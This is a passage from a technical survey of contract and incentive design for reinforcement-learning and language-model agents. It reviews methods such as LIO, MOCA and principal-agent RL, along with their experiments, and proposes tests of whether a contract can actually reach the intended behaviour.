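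The harder tests used S-shaped pay schedules. Galanti and colleagues obtained reference solutions for these by searching 10,000 contracts and 200 actions for each contract. The payoffs usually came close to the reference, but moderate gaps remained in some settings. The contracts often differed from the reference, which they explain by noting that several contracts can give the same payoffs. They also warn that flat or non-unique responses can make the derivative unreliable.

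Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, allow each agent to have several best responses. They replace the zero-slope condition with a requirement that each agent's payoff equal the highest it could get under the contract, which rules out local maxima that are not global. They choose payments and behaviour together and prove that their method converges to a stationary point of the principal's problem, which may not be the best contract. They also assume that agents break ties in the principal's favour, which gradient-trained agents have no reason to do.

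### Differentiating through a training step

The principal can also differentiate the agent's actual update. If the agent takes one step of size $\eta$, then

$$x' = x + \eta\,u_x(x,t), \qquad \frac{dx'}{dt} = \eta\,u_{xt}(x,t).$$

This involves no division by the second derivative, so it stays finite where branches end. It also applies to an agent that is still far from rest. For a longer stretch of training, the principal can apply the rule repeatedly:

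$$\frac{dx_{k+1}}{dt} = (1+\eta\,u_{xx})\frac{dx_k}{dt} + \eta\,u_{xt}.$$

Near a peak with $u_{xx}=-c$, the derivative after $K$ steps with step size $\eta$ is $1-(1-\eta c)^K$ times the resting-point derivative. In the success-bonus example, with a bonus of 0.8 and $\eta = 0.01$, this factor is 2.4 per cent after one step and 91 per cent after 100.

A principal that looks only one step ahead therefore sees the full cost of a bonus but hardly any of its benefit. At a bonus of 0.8, it would save about 0.84 per unit of bonus it cuts and lose only 0.003 from the immediate drop in effort. It would keep cutting until the bonus fell below 0.6 and the agent stopped working.

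Looking further ahead fixes this, but it does not reveal peaks in other basins. Once an agent has settled, the derivative gives information only about the peak it has reached. The principal has the most influence earlier, while the agent is near a valley. In the two-peaked example, if an agent starts at effort 4.1, a small early change to its effort grows about elevenfold by the time it reaches effort 5.

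### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, used the one-step derivative to train agents that pay each other. They call the method Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent has a policy for its own actions and an incentive function, a neural network that sets the rewards it gives to others based on what they do. Training repeats four steps:

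1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the game and from each other.
2. Each agent takes a gradient step on its policy, counting both kinds of reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own game reward in the new episode, minus a weighted cost for the rewards it gave in the first. To do this, it differentiates through the policy updates that the others made in step 2.

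Yang, Li and colleagues prove that two such agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Let $g$ be how much more agent 1 rewards agent 2 for cooperating than for defecting. Agent 2's slope in its own probability of cooperating is proportional to $g-1$. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's slope in $g$ is a positive constant. As a result, $g$ grows until it exceeds 1, which makes cooperation agent 2's dominant action. The same holds with the roles reversed.

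The proof assumes that agents lose nothing by giving rewards and that they adjust their probabilities directly. If agent 2 instead has a logistic policy and cooperates 1 per cent of the time, agent 1's slope in $g$ is about 10,000 times smaller than in the proof. The experiments used neural networks, but with forced exploration and an optimiser for the incentive function that rescales small gradients.

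In 20 runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' combined reward approached −2 per round, the value of mutual cooperation, compared with −4 for mutual defection. When one agent could give rewards and the other was an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the combined reward was close to −3, because the first agent defected while the second cooperated. LIO thus raises the return of the agent giving rewards, but this does not always produce the best result for the group.

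The second game, Escape Room, gives 10 to a player that leaves through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, which costs each of them 1. The best possible totals are 9 for two players with one at the lever and 8 for three players with two at the lever. LIO agents came close to both over 20 runs, while ordinary policy-gradient agents had negative totals. Agents that could give rewards as one of their ordinary actions sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. The same was true of LOLA, an earlier method in which agents anticipate how their actions will affect an opponent's next learning step. Yang, Li and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, whereas giving a reward changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes.

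In the third game, Cleanup, two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river elsewhere on the map. Over five runs, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, and the other picked the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they collected far more than ordinary learners or agents with a built-in dislike of inequality, and nearly as many as agents trained centrally on the joint reward. Late in training, however, the incentive function also rewarded cleaning attempts that missed the waste. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the function lost this distinction because the cleaner no longer missed. A contract learned in this way may therefore be accurate only for behaviour the agents still show.

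The basic method requires each agent to know the others' policy parameters and gradients. In a decentralised version, each agent instead fits a model of the others' policies and differentiates through simulated updates. Each agent still needs to know the others' observations, actions and rewards, and that they learn by policy gradients. This version solved both forms of Escape Room, though more slowly than the basic method.

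The results also depend on the weight given to the cost of rewards in the incentive function's objective. Yang, Li and colleagues set this weight to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. They used 1 in Escape Room, but with a lower learning rate for the cost. If the weight is too large, the rewards shrink to zero before the recipients have time to respond, as in the one-step calculation above. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest adapting the weight during training. They also propose differentiating through several updates to account for the longer-term effects of incentives. A principal that did this might also learn pay-then-stop contracts. The paper acknowledges that agents could use incentives to exploit one another.

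### Paying for external effects at a slower speed

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use a payment rule that requires no response derivative. Let $W(x)$ be the total payoff that the principal wants to maximise, and suppose it pays agent $i$ an amount $p_i$ per unit of $x_i$. The external effect of agent $i$'s choice is the difference between its marginal effect on $W$ and its marginal effect on the agent's own payoff:

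$$e_i(x) = \frac{\partial W}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

After each training step, the principal moves the payment a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards this value:

$$p_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,p_i + \beta\,e_i(x).$$

If payments and choices both stop changing, then $p_i=e_i(x)$. Agent $i$'s slope including the payment is then $\partial u_i/\partial x_i + p_i = \partial W/\partial x_i$, so every agent faces the slope of the total payoff. If $W$ is strictly concave, the process can therefore stop only at its maximum. The principal needs to know each agent's current slope, but not its whole payoff function or its learning rule.

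In one of their examples, the nested gradient gets stuck but the external-effect rule does not. Drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each equals the share of drivers using it. The average time is lowest, at 1/2, when drivers split equally between the roads. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the cheaper road and the average time is 1. A small toll change then has no effect, so the nested gradient is zero. The external-effect rule moves each toll towards the share of drivers on that road. If the tolls start at 3 and 0, the difference between them shrinks until some drivers switch, and both tolls end at 1/2.

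Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence when payments change on a slower timescale than the agents' choices. For example, the agents' step sizes could shrink like $k^{-0.6}$ and the principal's like $k^{-0.9}$, where $k$ counts training steps. The theorem also requires that:

- under every payment, the agents have exactly one Nash equilibrium, which varies continuously with the payment;
- under every fixed payment, the agents' learning converges to that equilibrium from every starting point;
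- the payment rule would converge if the agents were always at equilibrium;
- choices and payments remain bounded.

Two attractors under the same payment violate the second condition. If both are equilibria, they also violate the first, and the third becomes ambiguous because the payment rule depends on which equilibrium the agents choose. An earlier version of the work, *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that payments cannot converge if the agents' choices do not converge even under a fixed payment.

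The rule can still work outside these conditions. Suppose the agent with peaks at efforts 2 and 8 is stuck at 2, and the principal's payoff is $W=-(x-8)^2/2$. If payments change slowly, the agent is nearly always at rest and the payment rises at a rate proportional to $8-x$. Once the payment reaches about 0.24 per unit of effort, the low peak and the valley merge at effort 2.9. The agent then climbs to about 8.2, the payment falls back to zero, and effort settles at 8. The principal doesn't need to know where the valley is for the rule to produce this temporary bonus.

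If the principal wants effort 5 instead, the same rule never settles. The fixed-point result still holds, since a charge of 0.42 per unit makes the slope of the agent's payoff zero at effort 5. But that point is a local minimum of the payoff, so the agent moves away from it. When payments adjust slowly, effort rises slowly to 2.9, jumps to 8.2, falls slowly to 6.4, drops suddenly to 1.1, and then repeats the cycle. The payment swings between 0.24 and −0.79 per unit.

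A payment per unit cannot prevent this, because it changes the slope of the agent's payoff but not its curvature. Adding a charge of about 0.22 times the squared distance from effort 5 makes the payoff concave, and the rule then converges. For the same reason, payments per unit cannot turn a saddle into an attractor when there are several agents. One of Maheshwari and colleagues' guarantees, for agents linked in a network, requires the matrix $-J$ to be symmetric and positive definite, a condition the common-payoff game does not meet.

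### When the principal does not know which equilibrium the agents will choose

Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, show how several equilibria can mislead a principal that follows its gradient. In their example, a contract parameter $y$ and a constant $\epsilon$ set $c = y+\epsilon > 0$, and the agents' payoffs are

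$$u_1 = -\tfrac{c}{2}x_1^2 - x_1x_2, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac12 x_2^2 - c\,x_1x_2.$$

Both slopes equal $-(c\,x_1+x_2)$, so every point inside the agents' ranges with $x_2=-c\,x_1$ is an equilibrium. The principal observes which equilibrium the agents play, treats $x_1$ as fixed, and calculates how $x_2$ would respond to a change in $y$. If the agents keep switching between equilibria, the contract keeps changing too. If they choose by a consistent rule that depends on $y$, the contract settles, but at a point where the principal's true slope is not zero. A principal that accounts for this rule reaches its optimum.

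The starting point and the learning rates determine which equilibrium gradient agents reach. Because the two agents' slopes are identical, $x_1-x_2$ never changes when both learn at the same rate. With $c=1$, agents that start at $(1,0)$ end at $(1/2,-1/2)$, and agents that start at $(3,0)$ end at $(3/2,-3/2)$. If agent 1 learns twice as fast as agent 2, agents that start at $(1,0)$ end at $(1/3,-1/3)$. A principal that does not know the starting point and the learning rates cannot calculate its own slope correctly.

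Cianchi and colleagues therefore have the principal add a small incentive that makes the equilibrium unique. Each agent pays $\beta\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is a strongly convex function that is lowest at the behaviour the principal prefers. As $\beta$ shrinks, the unique equilibrium approaches the point on the original line with the lowest $\phi$. In each round, the principal tries two nearby contracts, compares the results and adjusts the contract while reducing $\beta$. They prove that the average squared slope of the principal's objective goes to zero.

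The proof assumes that the agents reach the new equilibrium before each comparison. Gradient agents take longer to reach it as $\beta$ falls, because only the added incentive moves them along the line of equilibria. The method also requires the original equilibria to form a convex set, such as a line, so it does not cover separate attractors. In the two-peaked example, an agent at effort 2 stays near that effort if the charge is too small to remove the false peak.

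### Contracts designed with a learned equilibrium solver

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) note that both kinds of derivative rely on a unique Nash equilibrium. They use correlated equilibria and a weaker version called coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to deviate before it sees its recommended action. A game can have many of these equilibria, so they select the one that spreads probability most evenly over joint actions. A pretrained neural network predicts this equilibrium, and they train a second network to produce contracts by differentiating through the first.

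They tested the contracts on random games in which two agents each had 2 to 16 actions and the principal observed one of 2 to 10 outcomes. They used the learned solver to calculate how much the principal gained compared with offering no contract, then repeated the calculation with a conventional solver that computes the equilibrium almost exactly. They also measured how much a local search could improve each contract.

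| Equilibrium | Solver | Average gain | Contracts that did no harm | Gain after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Learned | 0.25 | 79% | 0.51 |
| Correlated | Exact | 0.05 | 52% | 0.29 |
| Coarse correlated | Learned | 0.33 | 83% | 0.59 |
| Coarse correlated | Exact | 0.20 | 75% | 0.52 |

With correlated equilibria, four fifths of the gain disappeared under the exact solver, and almost half of the contracts left the principal worse off than with no contract. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the contract-writing network exploited errors in the learned solver, and propose retraining the solver on the games these contracts create.

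Gradient-trained agents may not reach the equilibrium that either solver selects, so better solvers would not remove the problem for them. A contract optimised against any model of the agents may exploit the model's errors, so a principal should test it on agents newly trained from a range of starting points before relying on it.

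## Experiments with trained agents under contracts

Several groups have trained agents under contracts, and most report total reward averaged over a handful of runs. That shows whether a contract worked with one training procedure. But when a contract fails, readers can seldom tell from total reward whether the agents were stuck, learning slowly, or doing as well as they could under a poor contract.

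### Contracts that agents propose to each other

In the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent proposes a contract of side payments before play starts, and any other agent can veto it. Their theorem, mentioned in the worked calculations, covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one without empty threats). It requires a rich enough set of contracts, which is demanding because the set must include transfers as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100, as much as an agent could earn in the whole game.

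Trained agents might miss these jointly optimal equilibria because the proposer takes the whole gain, which leaves the others indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the contract is worth 1 to the other player, so the proposer could demand a signing fee of almost 1. A best responder still signs, but a gradient-trained agent has a gradient towards signing that is close to zero.

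Christoffersen and colleagues tested five games, each with 2, 4 and 8 agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which agents decide how much to invest in a shared project, have a single move. The other three last many steps. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if agents eat too many at once. Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that Yang, Li and colleagues also used, and Emergency Merge simulates traffic. All agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, with five runs per setting. Training lasted one million steps in the single-move games and ten million in the others.

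The comparisons included agents that trained separately without contracts, agents that could give each other rewards but could not commit to doing so, and a single controller that chose everyone's actions to maximise total reward. Ordinary PPO on the game with contracts came close to the best results in several simpler settings, but not in Cleanup with four and eight agents.

Christoffersen and colleagues suggest two related reasons. Agents have to learn a response to each contract, and early in training they respond badly to most of them. A good contract then looks unattractive, so the proposer stops offering it and the others never learn to respond to it. Their remedy, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), splits training into two phases:

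1. The agents play under randomly drawn contracts that they cannot refuse, and learn how to behave under each.
2. They keep that behaviour fixed and learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

MOCA performed close to or better than the central controller in complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest. A perfectly trained central controller could not do worse than MOCA, so the controller's training must have fallen short in the games where MOCA beat it. MOCA did worse than the controller in the public goods game, and agents trained separately without contracts did best in two-agent Harvest. Christoffersen and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for these exceptions.

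### Whether the agents were stuck

The improvement under MOCA is consistent with agents having explored contracts poorly, but none of these results show that agents in Cleanup were stuck at a local optimum. Exploration would probably be worse with more agents, because an offer takes effect only if every agent accepts it. If each agent accepts half of all offers at the start of training, an offer takes effect one time in 4 with two agents and one time in 256 with eight.

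The payoff in Cleanup does have a flat stretch, however. Apples grow only when the amount of waste is below a threshold, so cleaning the first few squares may produce nothing. A contract that pays per square gives the cleaner a reason to clean from the start. But the proposer's payoff still has the flat stretch, because a little cleaning costs it money and grows no apples. The proposer may therefore give up on the contract before anyone has cleaned enough. MOCA's first phase would help with this too, because no agent can withdraw a contract in that phase. The randomly drawn contracts also include generous ones, and agents may learn to clean under these first and then do so for less pay. MOCA's success is therefore consistent with both explanations.

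The public goods game allows a clearer separation. Agent $i$ invests $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and receives

$$\frac{1.2}{N}\sum_j a_j - a_i.$$

Suppose a contract charges each agent $\phi$ per unit it holds back and divides the money equally among the others. The slope of an agent's payoff in its own investment is then $1.2/N - 1 + \phi$, regardless of how much any agent invests. Full investment is the best choice when $\phi$ exceeds 0.4 with two agents, 0.7 with four and 0.85 with eight. Because the slope is constant, the payoff has no local maximum below the global one, so a shortfall in investment would have to come from the choice of contract or from how the networks learn.

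In the larger Prisoner's Dilemmas, total reward can be almost the same at a false equilibrium as under full cooperation. With eight agents, each receives 8 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, cooperators receive 0 and defectors 9. Suppose a contract fines each defector 2 and divides the fine equally among the other agents. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is any outcome with one cooperator and seven defectors, where total reward is 63 instead of 64. The lone cooperator receives 0 and would receive −1 by defecting, plus the same share of the others' fines in both cases. If the agents adjust their probabilities of cooperating directly and start near one half, they move towards defection and end with a single cooperator.

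The group's total reward in that outcome is 63, compared with 64 under full cooperation, so one would have to count the cooperators to find out whether a contract produced cooperation in this game. The same two kinds of equilibrium exist for any fine between 1 and 9, and only a fine above 9 makes cooperation dominant.

The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds a theorem that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. It also describes a trade-off between the richness of the contract set and exploration. This matters for gradient-trained agents because a contract that improves the best equilibrium is of little use if the agents never try it during training.

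### A principal that learns what the agent values

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), a separate principal offers the agent a new contract in every state, and payments cannot be negative. The agent sees the offer and chooses a hidden action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state. A general procedure alternates between finding the agent's best policy given the principal's contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds.

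If this procedure solves both problems exactly, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within $T+1$ rounds, where $T$ is the number of steps in the game. Each round settles behaviour in at least one more layer of the game, starting from the end. The principal may earn less than if it could commit to a plan in advance, because subgame perfection rules out threats that the principal would not want to carry out.

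A small example from Ivanov and colleagues shows why small errors in the agent's estimates matter. In each state, working costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90 per cent of the time, while idling costs nothing and produces one 10 per cent of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. In a single state taken by itself, the smallest payment for a good outcome that makes working a best response is 1. At that payment the agent gets 0.1 on average whether it works or idles, so a tiny error in its estimates can lead it to idle, which cuts the principal's expected profit from 0.5 to 0.06.

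Ivanov and colleagues therefore allow small extra payments, which they call nudging. They prove that with nudging the principal's loss is at most proportional to the errors in the two learned value functions. The bound is looser if the agent's action is hard to infer from the outcomes. In the example, an extra 0.05 makes working better for the agent by 0.04 and still leaves the principal 0.455. That is enough for an agent that compares values accurately, but a nudge that corrects small errors may be far too weak to train an agent. With an advantage of 0.04, a logistic policy that initially works one time in a thousand would take about 25,000 units of time to reach even odds, by the formula from the worked calculations.

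The agents in these experiments use deep Q-learning. A neural network predicts the long-run reward from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, except when exploring. Gradient steps adjust the predictions rather than the action, so the agent can jump between distant actions. In the two-peaked example, an agent that has learned accurate values for both efforts switches from 2 to 8 immediately. It can still miss the better effort if its predictions are wrong, for instance about actions it has rarely tried. These experiments therefore test a different kind of reachability, which depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

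In randomly generated decision trees, the learned contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the principal's optimal payoff, even without nudging. They recommended the optimal action in only about 90 per cent of states, so the mistakes were probably in states that the agent seldom reached or that mattered little.

The Coin Game was the harder test. Two agents, one red and one blue, collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so total reward is highest when each leaves the other's coins alone. Several equilibria may exist in this game, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that independently trained agents need not converge to the intended one. The principal therefore recommends an action to each agent and tries to pay just enough to make following the recommendation a dominant strategy.

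The principal trained with full access to the agents' learned values, and its contracts were then tested on new agents that learned independently from scratch. Total reward matched that of fully cooperative agents, and payments came to slightly more than 30 per cent of it. The new agents followed the principal's advice in about 80 to 90 per cent of states. A simpler scheme that paid out the same amount as a constant proportion of total reward did much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, good results required a form of nudging.

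This study also checked the final policies, which few of the others did. The researchers fixed the red agent's policy, either to the recommended one or to the one it had learned, and compared the blue agent's return under its own learned policy with its return under the recommended one. The average ratio of the two returns stayed near 1 in both cases, although agents occasionally found slightly better policies. This comparison is a useful partial test of whether the recommendation is a best response, but it cannot rule out a better policy that neither the principal nor the blue agent found.

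### A principal that trains at the same time

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* is closer to gradient play. The principal and the agents start from random policies and learn by PPO, with the principal learning more slowly. The principal offers two agents the same share of the reward they collect, but can change the share from state to state. Agents differ in a hidden skill that scales their rewards, and each step of work lowers their payoff. They can reject a contract, which ends the game for them. All results are averages over five runs.

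The study compared four kinds of principal in a modified Coin Game and in Gather-Trade-Build, a game in which agents collect resources, trade and build houses. One principal maximised its own income and another always gave agents two thirds. The other two also valued either the agents' rewards or equality of wealth, with several weights for each:

| Principal | Total welfare, Coin Game | Total welfare, Gather-Trade-Build |
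|---|---|---|
| Maximises own income | 3.4 | 134.5 |
| Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 180.7 |
| Also values agents' rewards (rising weight) | 28.6, 34.4, 43.0, 21.2 | 172.3, 189.9, 146.3 |
| Also values equality (rising weight) | 44.6, 45.5, 44.7 | 306.4, 152.3, 173.7 |

The collapse in welfare in the first row must come from a change in what the agents did, because for given actions the share only moves money between the parties. Greed does not explain the collapse, since the greedy principal also did badly for itself. Given the total of 3.4 and the poorest party's average wealth of −0.2, its average income was at most 3.8. The fixed-share principal kept one third of the agents' rewards, or at least 15. A principal that maximised its income would have chosen a contract that paid it at least as much as the fixed one.

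The paper warns that a fast-learning principal would cut the agents' share before they learned to reject bad offers, and argues that contracts close to the agents' break-even point weaken their incentive to explore. The damage could last, as in the previous section's success-bonus example, where the principal's slope disappeared once the agent stopped working. The averages do not show whether this happened. One could test this by giving the collapsed agents a fixed share of two thirds and seeing whether they recovered.

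The third row is another sign of incomplete optimisation. If a principal fully optimises against a given pattern of responses, raising the weight on the agents' rewards cannot reduce those rewards. Yet in the Coin Game, welfare fell from 43.0 to 21.2 when the weight rose from 12 to 15. Unless the agents' costs rose steeply, either training did not find the best contract or five runs were too few to measure its results.

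In the Coin Game, a preference for equality brought welfare to the fixed-share level and raised the wealth of the poorest party from 11.2 to 14.7. In Gather-Trade-Build, the best average was 306.4, but the runs differed widely late in training. They may have reached different attractors, or some may have been slower. Listing the final results of all five runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

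### Searching over contracts by training agents under them

A principal can avoid modelling the agents' response by training agents under each candidate contract and measuring the result. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this in a version of Cleanup. Five agents harvest apples, and the principal can recruit up to five more to clean the river. The principal also sets a tax on the harvesters' rewards, which goes to the cleaners.

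Each evaluation requires a new round of multi-agent training, so the search can run only a few. It begins with ten contracts, fits statistical models to the results, and uses them to choose ten more. The models predict total performance and the probability that all agents will agree to take part. Molina Concha and colleagues repeated the search with five random seeds. The best contract included all five cleaners and set a tax of 0.04. Each harvester earned 49.96 on average, compared with 30.27 without cleaners, and each cleaner earned 0.28, just above its required minimum of zero.

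Unlike a search based on best responses, this search would reject a contract that is good in theory but that agents fail to learn. But the result depends on the training procedure, so a contract that passes may fail with another optimiser or starting policy. The mathematical problem also requires each agent to best-respond, while the search models only performance and participation. A contract could therefore score well because the agents failed to find a profitable deviation.

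The statistical models may also be inaccurate where behaviour changes abruptly, as effort does just below a bonus of 0.6 in the success-bonus example. A smooth curve through 20 points could easily miss such a drop. The best contract in the Cleanup search leaves cleaners very close to their minimum, so nearby taxes would be worth testing with more training runs.

### Language models that read contracts

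Language models can respond to a contract without being trained under it. In an early test, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* let language-model agents make contracts in Minecraft, and preliminary experiments suggested that contracting improved outcomes.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six language models in four social dilemmas and paired them in every combination. With no mechanism to support cooperation, all the models defected. The paper then tested four such mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, play with changing partners whose history is visible, a mediator that acts for players who delegate to it, and contracts that transfer payoffs between players. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation through repetition fell sharply when partners changed.

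They also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, and this increased cooperation further. The simulation used replicator dynamics, under which the share $s_i$ of model $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the model's payoff and $\bar u$ the population average. The equation resembles the softmax gradient, but here it changes only how common each model is. The models' weights stay the same, so nothing in the experiment can teach a model a new strategy.

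CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma shows why such a test provides little evidence about gradient reachability. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who undercuts to 4 gets 6. Repeated undercutting leads to both naming 2. If a contract makes anyone who names less than 5 pay the other player 1.50, undercutting from 5 to 4 yields only 4.50, so both naming 5 is an equilibrium. But both naming 2 is also an equilibrium. Leaving out the other player's payment, which is the same either way, a player facing someone who names 2 gets 0.50 by naming 2 and nothing by naming 5.

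A language model that reads the contract can work out that both players would do better at 5 and name 5 in the first round, but gradient agents that have already learned to name 2 almost every time would keep naming 2 under the same contract. A payment above 3 would make naming 5 dominant. CoopEval measures whether models can understand and use contracts, which matters for programs that read their instructions, but good results on it do not show that a contract can retrain agents that start from defection.

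Sreenivas and Larson trained their agents with the bandit algorithm described in the first section instead of gradient steps. Training lasted 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each. When the agent chose between a small and a larger Llama model for mathematics problems, it should in theory have switched to the larger model at a reward share of 0.367, and it learned to switch at 0.409. A second learner, acting as the principal, then tried 21 reward shares over 3,000 rounds while the agent's behaviour stayed fixed. The principal settled close to the predicted best share.

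The design made the agent's task easier in two ways. First, the agent received the reward share in a form taken from the theory's formula for its optimal payoff, so it did not have to discover how its payoff depended on the contract. Second, the budget grid left out most of the burn-in stretch. For the small reasoning model, which had a burn-in of 982 tokens, the lowest budget on mathematics problems was 1,000. The agent could neither start in the valley nor fall back to zero effort. All runs used a single random seed.

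Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the trained agent with three larger language models, which received the contract and the results of the last 20 rounds. Over 220 rounds, all three chose the stronger model more often at higher reward shares, as theory predicts. But they used fewer tokens than was optimal, and two of the three chose the stronger model too often at low shares. Choosing between the two models was evidently easier than finding the right amount of effort.

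### Measurements that would test reachability

Five successful runs are weak evidence that a contract is safe. If all five reach the intended behaviour, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It takes 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to 5 per cent. Different random seeds may also cover few starting points, because newly initialised networks often behave alike. An agent that has already learned to defect or idle may start in a different basin of attraction.

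A better test would start some agents untrained, some trained without the contract, and some trained under an older contract. Mahesh and colleagues used grids of starting points to map basins directly (see the section on stability), but their games had few parameters and they changed the learning rule instead of the contract. A complete map is impossible for large networks, but researchers could still take one policy that leads to the intended behaviour and one that does not, mix their action probabilities in varying proportions, train a network to imitate each mixture, and continue training under the contract. The proportion at which the outcome changes would locate the basin's boundary along one line.

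To check whether an agent's final policy is a best response, one can hold the other agents' policies fixed and train replacements for that agent from many starting points. Any improvement a replacement makes over the original agent's payoff is a lower bound on how much the original could have gained by changing its policy. If the original agent achieves the same gain with further training, it was learning slowly rather than stuck. Finding no gain is weaker evidence that the policy is a best response, since all the replacements may have missed the same distant policy. Including hand-written policies and the intended behaviour among the candidates would make the test stronger.

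For Cleanup with four or eight agents, two experiments would go a long way towards separating the explanations for the failure of ordinary contracting. Both impose a contract that MOCA selected, so that no agent has to propose or accept it. One starts with fresh agents and the other with agents that already clean the river:

| Fresh agents | Agents that already clean | Likely reason for the original failure |
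|---|---|---|
| Learn to clean | Keep cleaning | Agents did not find or accept the contract |
| Do not learn to clean | Keep cleaning | Fresh agents start outside the basin or learn too slowly |
| Do not learn to clean | Stop cleaning | Cleaning is not an attractor under this contract |

Longer training would help distinguish a wrong basin from slow learning in the second row. Another check is to gradually raise the payment for cleaning and then lower it, training the agents long enough to settle at each level. If they clean at a given payment on the way down but not on the way up, training has at least two attractors at that payment.
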